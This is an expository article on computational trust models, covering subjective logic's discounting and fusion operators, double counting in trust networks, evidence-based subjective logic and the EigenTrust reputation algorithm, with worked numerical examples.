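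The next table compares the operators in two cases, with every base rate at 0.5. When Alice trusts Bob, she rates him (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and he rates Carol the same. When she distrusts him, she rates him (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and he rates Carol (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

| Operator | Trusted Bob | P | Distrusted Bob | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty favouring | (0.49, 0.07, 0.44) | 0.71 | (0.08, 0.01, 0.91) | 0.54 |
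| Opposite belief favouring | (0.50, 0.14, 0.36) | 0.68 | (0.16, 0.65, 0.19) | 0.26 |
| Base rate sensitive | (0.56, 0.08, 0.36) | 0.74 | (0.12, 0.015, 0.865) | 0.55 |

The choice of operator matters little when Alice trusts Bob but a great deal when she doesn't. Jøsang and colleagues call the uncertainty favouring operator "safe and conservative" and say that the base rate sensitive one can be more intuitive in some situations but should be used with care.

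### Discounting by projected probability

In their 2015 paper on conflicting sources, Jøsang and colleagues discount by the projected probability of trust in the adviser. For a yes-or-no statement, this is the same formula as the base rate sensitive operator of 2006. They call it "uncertainty-favouring" discounting, but the 2006 paper used that name for a different operator, which multiplies by belief alone.

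The worked example starts with an opinion about the adviser of (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.75, its projected probability is 0.50. The adviser's own opinion is (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) with a base rate of 0.25, which also projects to 0.50. Multiplying the adviser's belief and disbelief by the projected probability of the first opinion, 0.50, gives (0.225, 0.175, 0.60), which projects to 0.375. The 2006 operator of the same name would instead multiply by the belief in the adviser, 0.20, giving (0.09, 0.07, 0.84) and a projected probability of 0.30.

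The 2015 paper also views certainty based on strangers more favourably. Alice is abroad and wants a restaurant where the locals eat. Bob, a local she has never met, recommends Xylo. She has no evidence about Bob but assumes that locals generally give good advice, so she forms a strong opinion of Xylo. Jøsang and colleagues offer this as an example of how discounting works intuitively in real life, though it has the same structure as the case the 2006 paper treated with caution. Alice then meets another traveller, who says that Xylo was very bad and had no locals in it. That gives her reason to revise her trust in Bob, which rested only on her assumption about locals.

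Both formulas still appear in the literature. Jøsang's 2016 tutorial uses the projected probability for discounting, while *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the 2006 formula that multiplies by belief. Two programs that implement subjective logic's discounting operator can therefore produce different results from the same opinions.

### Belief decays towards the base rate

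Suppose every link in a chain carries the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and Alice applies the uncertainty-favouring operator from 2006. The last three columns show her projected probability that Carol will do a good repair, for three base rates of good mechanics.

| Links | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | P, base rate 0.1 | P, base rate 0.5 | P, base rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.720 | 0.800 | 0.880 |
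| 2 | 0.490 | 0.070 | 0.440 | 0.534 | 0.710 | 0.886 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.049 | 0.608 | 0.404 | 0.647 | 0.890 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.968 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0.899 |

Belief and disbelief each fall by 30% with every extra link and approach zero, while uncertainty rises by the total amount they lose. The projected probability approaches the base rate, so it falls when the base rate is 0.5 and rises when the base rate is 0.9.

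A little algebra shows why. Let t be the multiplier that Alice applies to Bob's belief and disbelief. Her derived belief is tb₂ and her derived uncertainty is 1 − t(b₂ + d₂), so her projected probability is tb₂ + a₂(1 − t(b₂ + d₂)). Since b₂ + d₂ = 1 − u₂, this simplifies to:

P = a₂ + t(P₂ − a₂)

Here P₂ is the projected probability of Bob's own opinion. Discounting keeps a fraction t of the gap between Bob's estimate and the base rate. When the base rate is 0.9, Bob's estimate of 0.88 is 0.02 below it. One hop with t = 0.7 reduces the gap to 0.014 and a second reduces it to 0.0098, which gives the 0.886 and 0.890 in the table. The same equation holds for discounting by projected probability, with t equal to P₁.

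The rise occurs because Bob's report counts slightly against Carol. She did good work on seven of his eight visits, or 87.5%, while the town's average is 90%. The less Alice relies on the report, the closer her estimate of Carol stays to that average. Jøsang makes a related point in his 2016 tutorial, using tuberculosis, which has a low base rate. It would be wrong to call a patient likely to be infected and also call the estimate highly uncertain, because without much evidence the probability has to stay near the base rate. He describes trust as "diluted in a transitive chain", which is true of the confidence in an opinion but needn't be true of its probability.

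This can affect a decision. Suppose a job is worth giving to Carol only if the chance of a good repair is at least 0.885. Bob, who has used her garage eight times, puts the chance at 0.88, so he should look elsewhere. Alice, who has only heard about those visits from Bob, puts it at 0.886, so she should go ahead, though she would do slightly better picking a mechanic at random. If she doesn't want to act on so little evidence, she needs a second condition, such as a maximum uncertainty. With a maximum of 0.4, Bob's opinion would qualify but hers wouldn't.

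A more serious problem is that Alice adopts Bob's base rate for Carol without discounting it, in all three operators of 2006 and in the 2015 version. Suppose she distrusts Bob completely, at (0, 1, 0), and he states a base rate of 0.99. The uncertainty favouring operator discards his belief and disbelief but keeps his base rate, so her derived opinion is (0, 0, 1) with a base rate of 0.99. Its projected probability is also 0.99, which means her estimate comes entirely from an adviser she completely distrusts. The simplest remedy is for Alice to use her own base rate for mechanics. If she and Bob already agree on the base rate, the problem doesn't arise.

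### Foundations of the operators

Škorić and colleagues object that discounting doesn't fit the evidence on which subjective logic bases its opinions. When Alice combines independent reports, the good and bad experiences add up naturally. But the uncertainty favouring operator multiplies belief by belief, and it is hard to say how that affects the underlying experiences.

Suppose Alice's opinion of Bob is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and Bob has had 98 good repairs from Carol and no bad ones. Bob's opinion of Carol is then (0.98, 0, 0.02), and Alice's derived opinion of Carol is (0.686, 0, 0.314), which corresponds to about 4.4 good experiences. If Bob had 10,000 good repairs to report, her opinion would correspond to about 4.7. Once Bob has plenty of evidence, the strength of Alice's opinion depends almost entirely on her own experience of Bob. Škorić and colleagues find this counterintuitive and propose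 scaling down Bob's evidence instead of his opinion. They also see no compelling reason to multiply by belief in the adviser rather than by the projected probability.

However, scaling the evidence can give Alice a much stronger belief in Carol than in Bob, her only source. If she counted each of Bob's 98 good repairs as 0.7 of a repair, she would have 68.6 good experiences and a belief of about 0.97 in Carol. If Alice worries that Bob may be lying or may have mixed up two garages, a longer list of repairs from him shouldn't reassure her. Scaling is more reasonable if each of his reports has an independent chance of being wrong.

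Jøsang later became more critical of the operators. In *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning* (2012), Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh say that all the mathematical operators for transitivity in the literature "must be considered ad hoc". They expect any simple model to predict human trust rather poorly.

Their alternative treats a recommendation as evidence about Carol and asks how likely Bob would be to give it if she were good and if she were bad. This is conditional reasoning, which Jøsang, in *Conditional Reasoning with Subjective Logic*, describes as combining the links between statements with evidence about some of them to draw conclusions about others. With ordinary probabilities it amounts to Bayes' theorem. Suppose 60% of the town's mechanics are good, and Bob recommends 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones when people ask about them. The probability that Carol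 is good, given that he recommends her, is:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82

The same calculation covers both meanings of distrust. If Bob recommends 90% of good mechanics and 90% of bad ones, his recommendation gives Alice no information, and the probability that Carol is a good mechanic stays at the base rate of 0.6. If he recommends only 10% of good mechanics but 90% of bad ones, the probability drops to about 0.14, so his recommendation is evidence against Carol. Alice doesn't have to choose between operators for ignorant and deceitful advisers, because the two percentages describe which kind Bob is. In subjective logic, she can replace each percentage with an opinion, so that her conclusion about Carol reflects her uncertainty about Bob's habits.

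Conditionals are a better foundation than multiplying opinions, but they require Alice to know how Bob treats bad mechanics as well as good ones. People seldom hear about the mechanics their friends decided not to recommend. In 2015 Jøsang and colleagues still described conditionals as the general way to represent discounting, but used the simpler formula as a special case.

### Tests in simulated networks

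With no physical benchmark, researchers can still invent a population whose reliability they know and see which operator comes closest to it. Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2015) did this in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*. They began with an analyst who asks a sensor whether an area contains a certain type of weapon, knowing that the sensor has sometimes failed. From this case they drew three requirements for discounting:

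- If the source is certain that the statement is true, the analyst's opinion of the statement should equal the analyst's opinion of the source.
- If the source is completely uncertain, the analyst should be completely uncertain too.
- The analyst's belief in the statement should never exceed the analyst's belief in the source.

The uncertainty favouring operator meets the last two requirements but fails the one about a certain source. If the analyst's opinion of the sensor is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and the sensor is certain, the operator gives (0.7, 0, 0.3). Belief stays at 0.7, but the 0.1 of disbelief becomes uncertainty.

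Whether this is a fault depends on how the source fails. A 10% failure rate is some evidence that a sensor's report is false if a failed sensor reports the opposite of the truth, but a reason for uncertainty if it produces random readings. For Alice, the requirement would mean that Bob's past bad recommendations count as evidence that Carol does bad work. The opposite belief favouring operator, which Cerutti and colleagues did not assess, meets this requirement but can give a belief above the limit. The base rate sensitive operator can also exceed the limit if some uncertainty about the source counts as trust and the source is confident enough. With a base rate of 0.5, a certain report from the same sensor would give a belief of 0.8, above the analyst's belief of 0.7 in the sensor.

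Cerutti and colleagues tested four new operators that meet all three requirements. The simplest, which they call naïve, multiplies the beliefs as before but adds the source's disbelief in full. Two links of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) give (0.49, 0.17, 0.34). Its obvious flaw is that the analyst must agree with a source who is certain that a statement is false, however little the analyst trusts that source. The other three operators are geometric. They represent opinions as points in a triangle whose corners are full belief, full disbelief and full uncertainty, and move the source's opinion into the region where belief is no higher than belief in the source. They differ in how much uncertainty the move can leave.

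Each simulated network had 50 agents, and each agent had a randomly chosen probability of telling the truth. The chance that one agent could contact another ranged from 5% to 25%. The agents first asked each of their contacts, between 2 and 29 times, a question with a known answer, and turned the counts of true and false answers into opinions. One agent, the explorer, then tried to judge the agents it couldn't contact directly. It asked its contacts whom they knew and what they thought of those agents, and repeated the process until it found no new agents. An agent that lied about another gave a random opinion. The study covered 1,250 explorations.

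Cerutti and colleagues measured error in two ways, as the difference between the estimated and true probabilities that an agent would be truthful, and as the geometric distance between the explorer's opinion and an ideal opinion with no uncertainty. The table gives the median errors for each new operator and for Jøsang's in the matching runs, with the geometric operators in order of their results.

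| New operator | Error in probability: new / Jøsang | Score | Geometric distance: new / Jøsang | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best geometric | 0.141 / 0.144 | +5% | 0.415 / 0.585 | +56% |
| Naïve | 0.156 / 0.155 | −5% | 0.454 / 0.608 | +54% |
| Middle geometric | 0.143 / 0.142 | −8% | 0.457 / 0.584 | +45% |
| Worst geometric | 0.163 / 0.145 | −19% | 0.607 / 0.593 | −14% |

The scores come from a statistical test that ranks the differences between paired results, so they are not percentage reductions in error. A score of +5% corresponds to a fall in the median error from 0.144 to 0.141, or about 2%, and a score of +56% to a fall of about 29%. All the differences were statistically significant, but the rank sums imply more than 400,000 pairs, and with that many even a tiny difference will be significant.

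The large gains on geometric distance are weak evidence for the new operators, because this measure penalises uncertainty even when the probability is right. Suppose an agent tells the truth exactly half the time, so the ideal opinion is (0.5, 0.5, 0). An explorer who is completely uncertain, with opinion (0, 0, 1), has the correct projected probability of 0.5 but a geometric distance of about 1.22. An explorer who is certain that the agent tells the truth 80% of the time is wrong by 0.3, yet has a distance of only about 0.42. An operator that leaves less uncertainty can therefore score well without estimating the probability any better. On the error in probability, which matters more for most decisions, only one of the four beat Jøsang's operator, and only slightly.

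Cerutti and colleagues also paired each new discounting operator with a new way of fusing reports, but tested Jøsang's operator with his own fusion method, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from discounting. The simulated agents were simpler than real advisers because each was as truthful about other agents as about the test question, which removes the difference between functional and referral trust. Every base rate was 0.5, so the tests didn't examine the rise in probability that a high base rate can produce. Cerutti and colleagues planned to test real cases next.

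### Uses and revisions since 2025

Researchers now apply these operators to machine learning as well as to people. For data that several people have labelled, sometimes inconsistently, *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) discounts each person's label by an opinion of that person's reliability and then fuses the results, so each chain has only one adviser. *PaTAS* (2025) uses discounting and fusion to propagate trust through a neural network. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses opinions to update confidence in safety claims as measurements arrive from a running system.

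Some recent work changes the opinion itself. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) studies debates between language models, in which a model may give up its own reasoning and follow the group. Each model has one overall uncertainty and a belief for every other model, which represents its tendency to consult that peer. The method replaces the usual constant 2 with the number of models in the debate when calculating uncertainty. With ten models and ten units of evidence, uncertainty is 10/20, or 0.5, instead of 2/12, or about 0.17. Opinions in a large group therefore respond more slowly to evidence, the effect Jøsang warned about in 2016.

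Other researchers have revised discounting for social networks. *Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks* (2019) points out that a standard opinion always contains two units of uncertain evidence, and develops a three-valued version of subjective logic with its own discounting rule. According to *LLM4Trust* (2026), OpinionWalk uses operators from this version to evaluate trust across a network. NeuralWalk trains a neural network to learn how trust propagates, so the designer doesn't have to choose a formula. It needs a lot of computation, and *LLM4Trust* explores whether language models can evaluate trust instead.

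## Combining several chains without counting evidence twice

Discounting leaves Alice less certain than the person advising her, but she can recover some of that certainty by asking other people. For example, if both links are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the uncertainty favouring operator gives her an opinion of (0.49, 0.07, 0.44) for Carol. If Erin is as good an adviser as Bob and has had her own car repaired at the garage with the same results, her chain gives the same opinion. Fusing the two chains gives Alice (0.63, 0.09, 0.28). Adding a third such chain gives her (0.69, 0.10, 0.21), which is almost the same opinion each adviser holds.

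This works only if the advisers have had different experiences of Carol. If Erin has never used the garage and is repeating what Bob told her, fusing her chain with his makes Alice more confident without adding any evidence.

### Adding evidence and averaging it

The operator behind these figures is cumulative fusion. For two opinions with the same base rate, it gives:

- b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)
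- d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)
- u = u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

The formulas simply add up good and bad experiences. An opinion is equivalent to 2b/u good experiences and 2d/u bad ones, so each of Alice's chains contributes about 2.23 good and 0.32 bad. Two chains contribute twice as much, and converting the totals back into an opinion gives the result above.

Averaging fusion takes the mean of the experiences instead of the sum:

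- b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂)
- d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂)
- u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

*Fission of Opinions in Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2009) uses two sensors observing the same process to explain when to add evidence and when to average it. If the sensors observe the process at different times, their evidence is separate and should be added. If they observe it at the same time, they have seen the same events, perhaps interpreting them differently, and averaging is appropriate. *PaTAS*, which propagates trust through a neural network, uses averaging throughout.

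| Two opinions of Carol | Cumulative fusion | Averaging fusion |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.778, 0.111, 0.111) | (0.700, 0.100, 0.200) |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) | (0.450, 0.450, 0.100) |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0, 0, 1) | (0.700, 0.100, 0.200) | (0.583, 0.083, 0.333) |

The last row shows that averaging makes Alice less certain when she asks somebody who knows nothing about Carol. Weighted belief fusion avoids this by weighting each opinion according to its certainty, so a completely uncertain adviser has no influence.

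The order also matters when more than two opinions are averaged two at a time. Suppose three people report 2, 2 and 20 good repairs, and no bad ones. Averaging all three at once gives 8 repairs and a belief of 0.80. If Alice averages the first two reports and then averages the result with the third, she gets 11 repairs and a belief of 0.85. If she leaves one of the smaller reports until last, she gets 6.5 repairs and a belief of 0.76. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) avoids these differences with formulas that combine all the opinions at once. It also corrects earlier formulas that divided by zero when at least two sources were completely certain and another was not. The correction discards the less certain opinions, because an opinion with no uncertainty represents infinite evidence.

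In many real cases, the evidence overlaps only partly, so neither operator fits exactly. Suppose Bob and Erin each report seven good repairs and one bad one, but half of each person's evidence comes from a car they share. Jøsang and colleagues would average the shared half and add the rest, giving 10.5 good repairs and 1.5 bad ones, or (0.75, 0.11, 0.14), before any discounting. Alice needs to know how much the reports overlap to use this method, and she often won't.

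Independence can be hard to define. Škorić and colleagues argue that independent sources can measure related things, since one sensor can make independent observations at different times. They call two observations independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Taken literally, this is too strict, because while Alice is still finding out how good Carol is, one good repair raises the probability she assigns to another. Cumulative fusion requires only that, for a mechanic of a given skill, the outcome of one repair doesn't affect the outcome of the next. Separate advisers can fail a similar test if they share a source of error, as two AI agents built on the same model might.

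### Mass hysteria from a single source

Jøsang and colleagues show how severe double counting can become in an example they call mass hysteria. Person A recommends their opinion about a statement to six others, B to G. B hears only from A, C hears from A and B, D hears from A, B and C, and so on until G has six recommendations. A's opinion about the statement and everyone's opinions of each other as advisers are all (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Nobody realises that all the recommendations started with A.

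If G fuses the six recommendations as though they were independent, the result is (0.76, 0.11, 0.13), but A's recommendation alone justifies only (0.49, 0.07, 0.44). A's opinion is equivalent to eight experiences, which G should count as about two and a half after discounting. The fused opinion is equivalent to about thirteen, so G is more certain than A, the only person with any evidence.

These figures result when each person fuses everything they have heard before passing it on. The network contains 32 paths from G to A, and if G fused all of them separately, the result would be even stronger, at (0.805, 0.115, 0.080). Jøsang and colleagues add that in real life an opinion can also return to the person who started it, who may take it as confirmation and repeat it with more confidence.

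Averaging doesn't solve the problem. If everyone averaged what they heard, G would end up with (0.33, 0.05, 0.62). This is weaker than A's recommendation justifies, because the second-hand versions dilute it. To get the right answer, G has to know that the six recommendations have the same origin and count only A's.

### Networks with no canonical form

If Alice knows the whole network, she can check whether she is using any link twice. Jøsang and Bhuiyan, in *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, require the expression for her derived trust to be in canonical form, meaning that each link appears only once. Some repetition is easy to remove. Suppose Bob has asked both Dave and Erin about Carol. Alice's link to Bob is part of both chains, but she can first fuse what Dave and Erin say and then discount the result once by her trust in Bob.

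Other networks have no canonical form. Suppose Alice trusts Bob and Erin as advisers, Bob also trusts Erin's advice, and both advisers have used Carol's garage. Three chains lead from Alice to Carol: through Bob, through Erin, and through Bob and then Erin. Alice's link to Bob and Erin's link to Carol each appear in two of these chains, and no rearrangement uses every link exactly once.

The usual solution is to delete the least certain chains until the remaining network has a canonical form. If every link in this network is (0.9, 0, 0.1), the longest chain is the least certain, with a belief of 0.729, so Bob's link to Erin is deleted. The two remaining chains each have a belief of 0.81, and fusing them gives (0.895, 0, 0.105).

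Because deletion discards information, Jøsang and Bhuiyan compared it with edge splitting, which divides a shared link's evidence between the chains that use it. Alice's opinion of Bob is worth 18 good experiences, so an equal split gives each chain a link worth 9. Dividing both shared links equally leaves an uncertainty of 0.123, higher than the 0.105 from deletion. The best division gives all the evidence to the two short chains and none to the long one, which amounts to deleting Bob's link to Erin. Jøsang and Bhuiyan took this as a strong indication that deletion gives optimal results, but acknowledged trying only one set of opinions.

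The result doesn't hold when the shared links are much stronger than the others. Suppose Alice has had 998 good experiences of Bob's advice and Erin has had 998 good repairs from Carol, while each of the other three links rests on two good experiences. Deleting Bob's link to Erin leaves an uncertainty of 0.334. Splitting the shared links equally instead leaves 0.252, because 499 good experiences support almost as strong an opinion as 998. Low uncertainty is a questionable goal anyway, since double counting also lowers it.

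Loops are a harder problem. If Bob and Erin trust each other's advice, Alice's trust in Bob depends partly on her trust in Erin, which depends partly on her trust in Bob. She could substitute one expression into the other forever, and each round would count her original link to Bob again. Edge splitting can't handle loops, so she has to delete a link.

### Scaling the evidence instead of the opinion

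Škorić and colleagues trace these problems to the mismatch between adding evidence and multiplying opinions. In their main example, Bob tests on Monday whether chocolate has medicinal qualities and forms the opinion (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). On Tuesday he runs more tests and forms an independent opinion, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Alice's opinion of Bob is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). She can discount each day's opinion and then fuse the results, or fuse the two opinions first and discount once.

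| Order | Subjective logic | Evidence scaled by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, then fuse | (0.314, 0.341, 0.345) | (0.359, 0.513, 0.128) |
| Fuse, then discount | (0.227, 0.324, 0.449) | (0.359, 0.513, 0.128) |

Under the rules of subjective logic, the second order is correct, because the first uses Alice's opinion of Bob twice. If Bob is a careless experimenter, both days' results are suspect, so they aren't independent for Alice even if the experiments were. But Škorić and colleagues think the order shouldn't matter, since Bob has the same evidence in both cases.

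Their remedy of scaling Bob's evidence is the basis of evidence-based subjective logic, or EBSL. If his opinion is (b₂, d₂, u₂) and Alice accepts a fraction g of his good and bad experiences, her opinion is:

(gb₂, gd₂, u₂) / (g(b₂ + d₂) + u₂)

The fraction g, between 0 and 1, depends on Alice's opinion of Bob. It could be her belief in him, the square root of that belief, or the projected probability, which would give some weight to a stranger's evidence. Jøsang had already used the same scaling to split opinions. In the chocolate example, Bob's two days amount to 9.33 good and 13.33 bad experiences. With g = 0.6, Alice counts 5.6 and 8, whether she scales each day's evidence or the total. With this scaling, discounting distributes over fusion, so discounting a combined report gives the same result as combining the discounted parts.

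In exchange, the operator loses associativity, so the result for a longer chain depends on how its links are grouped. Suppose Alice's opinion of Bob, Bob's opinion of Dave and Dave's opinion of Carol are all (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), with g equal to belief. If Dave's report reaches Alice through Bob, Bob and Alice each scale the evidence by 0.7, and Alice gets (0.58, 0.08, 0.34). If everybody publishes their opinions, Alice first works out her own opinion of Dave, with a belief of 0.64, then scales his evidence by that belief and gets (0.63, 0.09, 0.28).

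Škorić and colleagues say the loss of associativity isn't a problem because evidence moves along a chain in a definite order. They assume that people publish their opinions, and note that the other grouping applies when people only pass opinions along. As a chain of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) links grows, belief falls towards zero if people only pass opinions along, but levels off at 0.625 if they publish them.

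Alice can now calculate her trust in everybody by iteration:

1. She starts with her direct opinions of other people.
2. She scales everybody's published opinions by her current trust in them.
3. She adds the scaled evidence about each person to her own direct evidence.
4. She repeats the second and third steps, always starting from her original direct evidence, until the results stop changing.

This requires no canonical form or deletions. A link may appear several times in the calculation, but in the earlier positions it only sets a weight, and its evidence is added to the total only once. Alice's evidence about a person therefore cannot exceed the total evidence in everyone's direct opinions of that person.

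Loops can still let indirect evidence overwhelm direct evidence. Suppose Alice rates Bob at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), Bob rates Erin at (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and Erin reports 10,000 good experiences of Bob's advice and no bad ones. Alice knows of Erin only through Bob, yet the iteration raises her belief in Bob from 0.1 to about 0.997. Škorić and colleagues call this a danger of allowing opinions close to full belief.

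### Tests of evidence-based subjective logic

Škorić and colleagues tested their method on an invented network of seven users, in which user 1 wants to judge a statement that only user 7 has evidence about. User 1 has had 400 good and 300 bad experiences with user 2. User 2 has had 10 good and 5 bad experiences with user 3. Several links, each with 500 good experiences and no bad ones, lead from user 3 to user 6. User 6 has had 5 good and 5 bad experiences with user 7. The table shows how much evidence about the statement reaches user 1.

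| Method | User 7 has 10 for, 90 against | User 7 has 10 for, 900 against |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective logic with double counting | 0.065 for, 0.582 against | 0.007 for, 0.655 against |
| Subjective logic in canonical form | 0.032 for, 0.284 against | 0.004 for, 0.319 against |
| EBSL, g = belief | 4.17 for, 37.5 against | 4.17 for, 374.9 against |
| EBSL, g = square root of belief | 6.46 for, 58.1 against | 6.46 for, 580.9 against |

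Under EBSL, ten times as much evidence against the statement at the source gives user 1 ten times as much evidence against it. Škorić and colleagues expected this result, which follows directly from scaling the evidence. The test therefore confirms that the method works as designed, but it doesn't show that its answers are more accurate. The researchers accept that numerical experiments can't settle which approach is right.

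The example also shows a weakness, because strong links later in a chain can hide weak ones near the start. With g equal to belief, user 1 accepts about 0.417 of user 7's evidence, almost exactly user 6's own belief in user 7. User 1's doubts about user 2 and user 2's doubts about user 3 have almost no effect, because scaling 500 good experiences by about a half still leaves around 270, enough for nearly full belief in the next user.

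A second test used records of 44,796 data transfers among 10,364 nodes in Tribler, a file-sharing program. Škorić and colleagues grouped the nodes into 200 clusters and treated uploads as good evidence and downloads as bad. The iteration settled after 47 rounds when g was equal to belief and after 24 when g was the square root of belief. With ordinary discounting, it hadn't settled after 1,000. EBSL spread more evidence through the network, which they count as an advantage, though more evidence helps users only if it is reliable. The test shows that the calculation is practical on real data, but the researchers left attacks such as self-promotion for later work.

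Another version makes g proportional to the number of good experiences with the adviser, which restores associativity. But it leaves out bad experiences with the adviser and lost nearly all the evidence in both tests.

### How much one adviser's report can be worth

The case for EBSL depends partly on the complaint that ordinary discounting makes Bob's evidence disappear. Suppose Alice has had p good experiences of Bob's advice, Bob has had q good repairs from Carol, and neither has had a bad one. Škorić and colleagues calculate that as q grows, the evidence in Alice's derived opinion approaches p/4. They make an algebraic slip by using 1/u = 1 + 2p + 2n, where n is the number of bad experiences, when their own definition of uncertainty, u = 2/(p + n + 2), gives 1/u = 1 + p/2 + n/2.

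The correct limit is p. Alice's derived belief is pq/((p + 2)(q + 2)), and the rest of her opinion is uncertainty. Converting this back into evidence gives pq/(p + q + 2), which approaches p as q grows. If Bob has given her eight good recommendations, his report can count as almost eight experiences for her, whereas the mistaken formula would limit it to two.

The complaint is still partly right because a limit remains, but the corrected limit is sensible. Even a completely certain report counts for no more than the evidence that its reporter gives good advice. Cerutti and colleagues make a similar idea a requirement for discounting. Škorić and colleagues reject that requirement because certainty represents infinite evidence, and any fraction of infinite evidence is still infinite.

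EBSL can give Alice more confidence in Carol than the risk of a false report justifies. Alice's eight good experiences of Bob's advice give g = 0.8, and if he reports 10,000 good repairs, EBSL gives her a belief in Carol above 0.999. Suppose she puts the chance that Bob is reliable at 0.9, which is the projected probability of her opinion of him at a base rate of 0.5. If he is reliable, Carol is almost certainly good. If he isn't, Alice learns nothing from his report, and the chance that Carol is good is 0.5. Her probability for Carol should therefore be about (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. The base rate sensitive operator gives the same figure, and the uncertainty favouring operator gives 0.90.

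Because each adviser can contribute only a limited amount of evidence, Alice also has a reason to ask more people instead of asking Bob for more details. If ten independent advisers with records like Bob's were all certain that Carol was good, their reports would together count as 80 good experiences, enough for a belief of about 0.98.

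## EigenTrust and reputation as a flow

In evidence-based subjective logic, Alice repeats a calculation until she has her own estimate of everyone in the network. EigenTrust also repeats a calculation until the results settle, but it produces one score per member, which everyone uses. It treats trust as a fixed quantity that flows between members according to their ratings of one another.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust for peer-to-peer file sharing, in which peers download files directly from each other (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003). Malicious peers were answering almost any request with decoy files that didn't work. Because these peers could produce unlimited decoys, Kamvar and colleagues tried to identify the malicious peers instead of the decoy files.

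### From local ratings to one global score

A peer rates each download as good or bad. Peer i's local score for peer j, sᵢⱼ, is the number of good downloads from j minus the number of bad ones. Suppose Alice has 10 good downloads and 2 bad ones from Bob, 3 good and 1 bad from Erin, and 1 good and 5 bad from Mallory. Her local scores are 8 for Bob, 2 for Erin and −4 for Mallory.

If EigenTrust used these scores directly, Mallory could give a friend a score of a million and outweigh everybody else. It therefore counts negative scores as zero and converts the rest into shares that add up to 1:

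cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

Alice's shares are 0.8 for Bob, 0.2 for Erin and 0 for Mallory. She has one unit of trust to give out, however many files she downloads.

To learn about peers she hasn't dealt with, Alice asks the peers she knows and weights their answers by her trust in them:

tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼcⱼₖ

If Bob gives Carol a share of 0.5 and Erin gives her 0.1, Alice's derived trust in Carol is (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.42. The formula multiplies the shares along each chain and adds the results. This doesn't reduce the total trust, because Bob and Erin each divide all the trust they receive from Alice among their peers. Her derived values for all peers therefore still add up to 1.

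Let C be the table, or matrix, of everybody's shares, and let cᵢ be Alice's own list. Asking her friends gives Cᵀcᵢ, where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped. Asking her friends' friends gives (Cᵀ)²cᵢ. With more rounds, the values eventually settle, provided a chain of trust leads from every peer to every other and the trust doesn't just circulate in a fixed cycle.

They also settle on the same values whoever starts the process. The final list, t, satisfies t = Cᵀt, which makes it the principal left eigenvector of C and gives the algorithm its name. Each peer's score is the sum of the shares it receives, weighted by the scores of the peers who give them. Alice and Carol see the same scores, so Alice's own experience gets no extra weight in the scores she sees. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer could mix the global scores with its own ratings to avoid one that has served it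 badly but serves everybody else well.

EigenTrust relies on the assumption that peers that provide good files are also likely to report honestly on others. Alice's share for Bob measures functional trust because it is based on his files, but the formula also uses it as referral trust to decide how much his ratings count. PGP separates the two, so Alice can be sure of Carol's key without relying on Carol's signatures. In EigenTrust, a peer's influence over other peers' scores equals the trust it earns by sharing files.

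### The restart and the length of a chain

A few peers have a special role. Kamvar and colleagues call them pre-trusted peers and suggest choosing the network's designers or first members, who have little reason to destroy what they built. The list p divides one unit of trust among them and gives everybody else zero. A peer who has no positive ratings to report passes its trust to them. In every round, a fraction a of all the trust also goes back to them, which gives the full equation:

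t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

We can picture this as a program that moves from peer to peer, choosing each next peer with probabilities given by the current peer's shares. At each step, it instead jumps back to a pre-trusted peer with probability a. A peer's score is the fraction of time the program spends at that peer in the long run.

Take a network of three peers with a = 0.1. P is pre-trusted and trusts only Q, Q trusts only R, and R trusts nobody, so its trust returns to P. The equations are:

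- P = 0.1 + 0.9R
- Q = 0.9P
- R = 0.9Q

Substituting gives P = 0.1 + 0.729P, so P is 0.369, Q is 0.332 and R is 0.299.

To see where the decline from P to R comes from, replace the t on the right of the full equation with the whole right-hand side, and keep doing so. The result is a series:

t = ap + a(1 − a)Cᵀp + a(1 − a)²(Cᵀ)²p + …

or t = aΣ(1 − a)ᵏ(Cᵀ)ᵏp, with k running from zero upwards. The term for k contains the trust that has travelled k hops from the pre-trusted peers. In the example, P starts with 0.1, Q receives 0.09 from it, R receives 0.081 from Q, and 0.0729 comes back to P. P's score of 0.369 is the total of its visits: 0.1 + 0.0729 + 0.0531 and so on.

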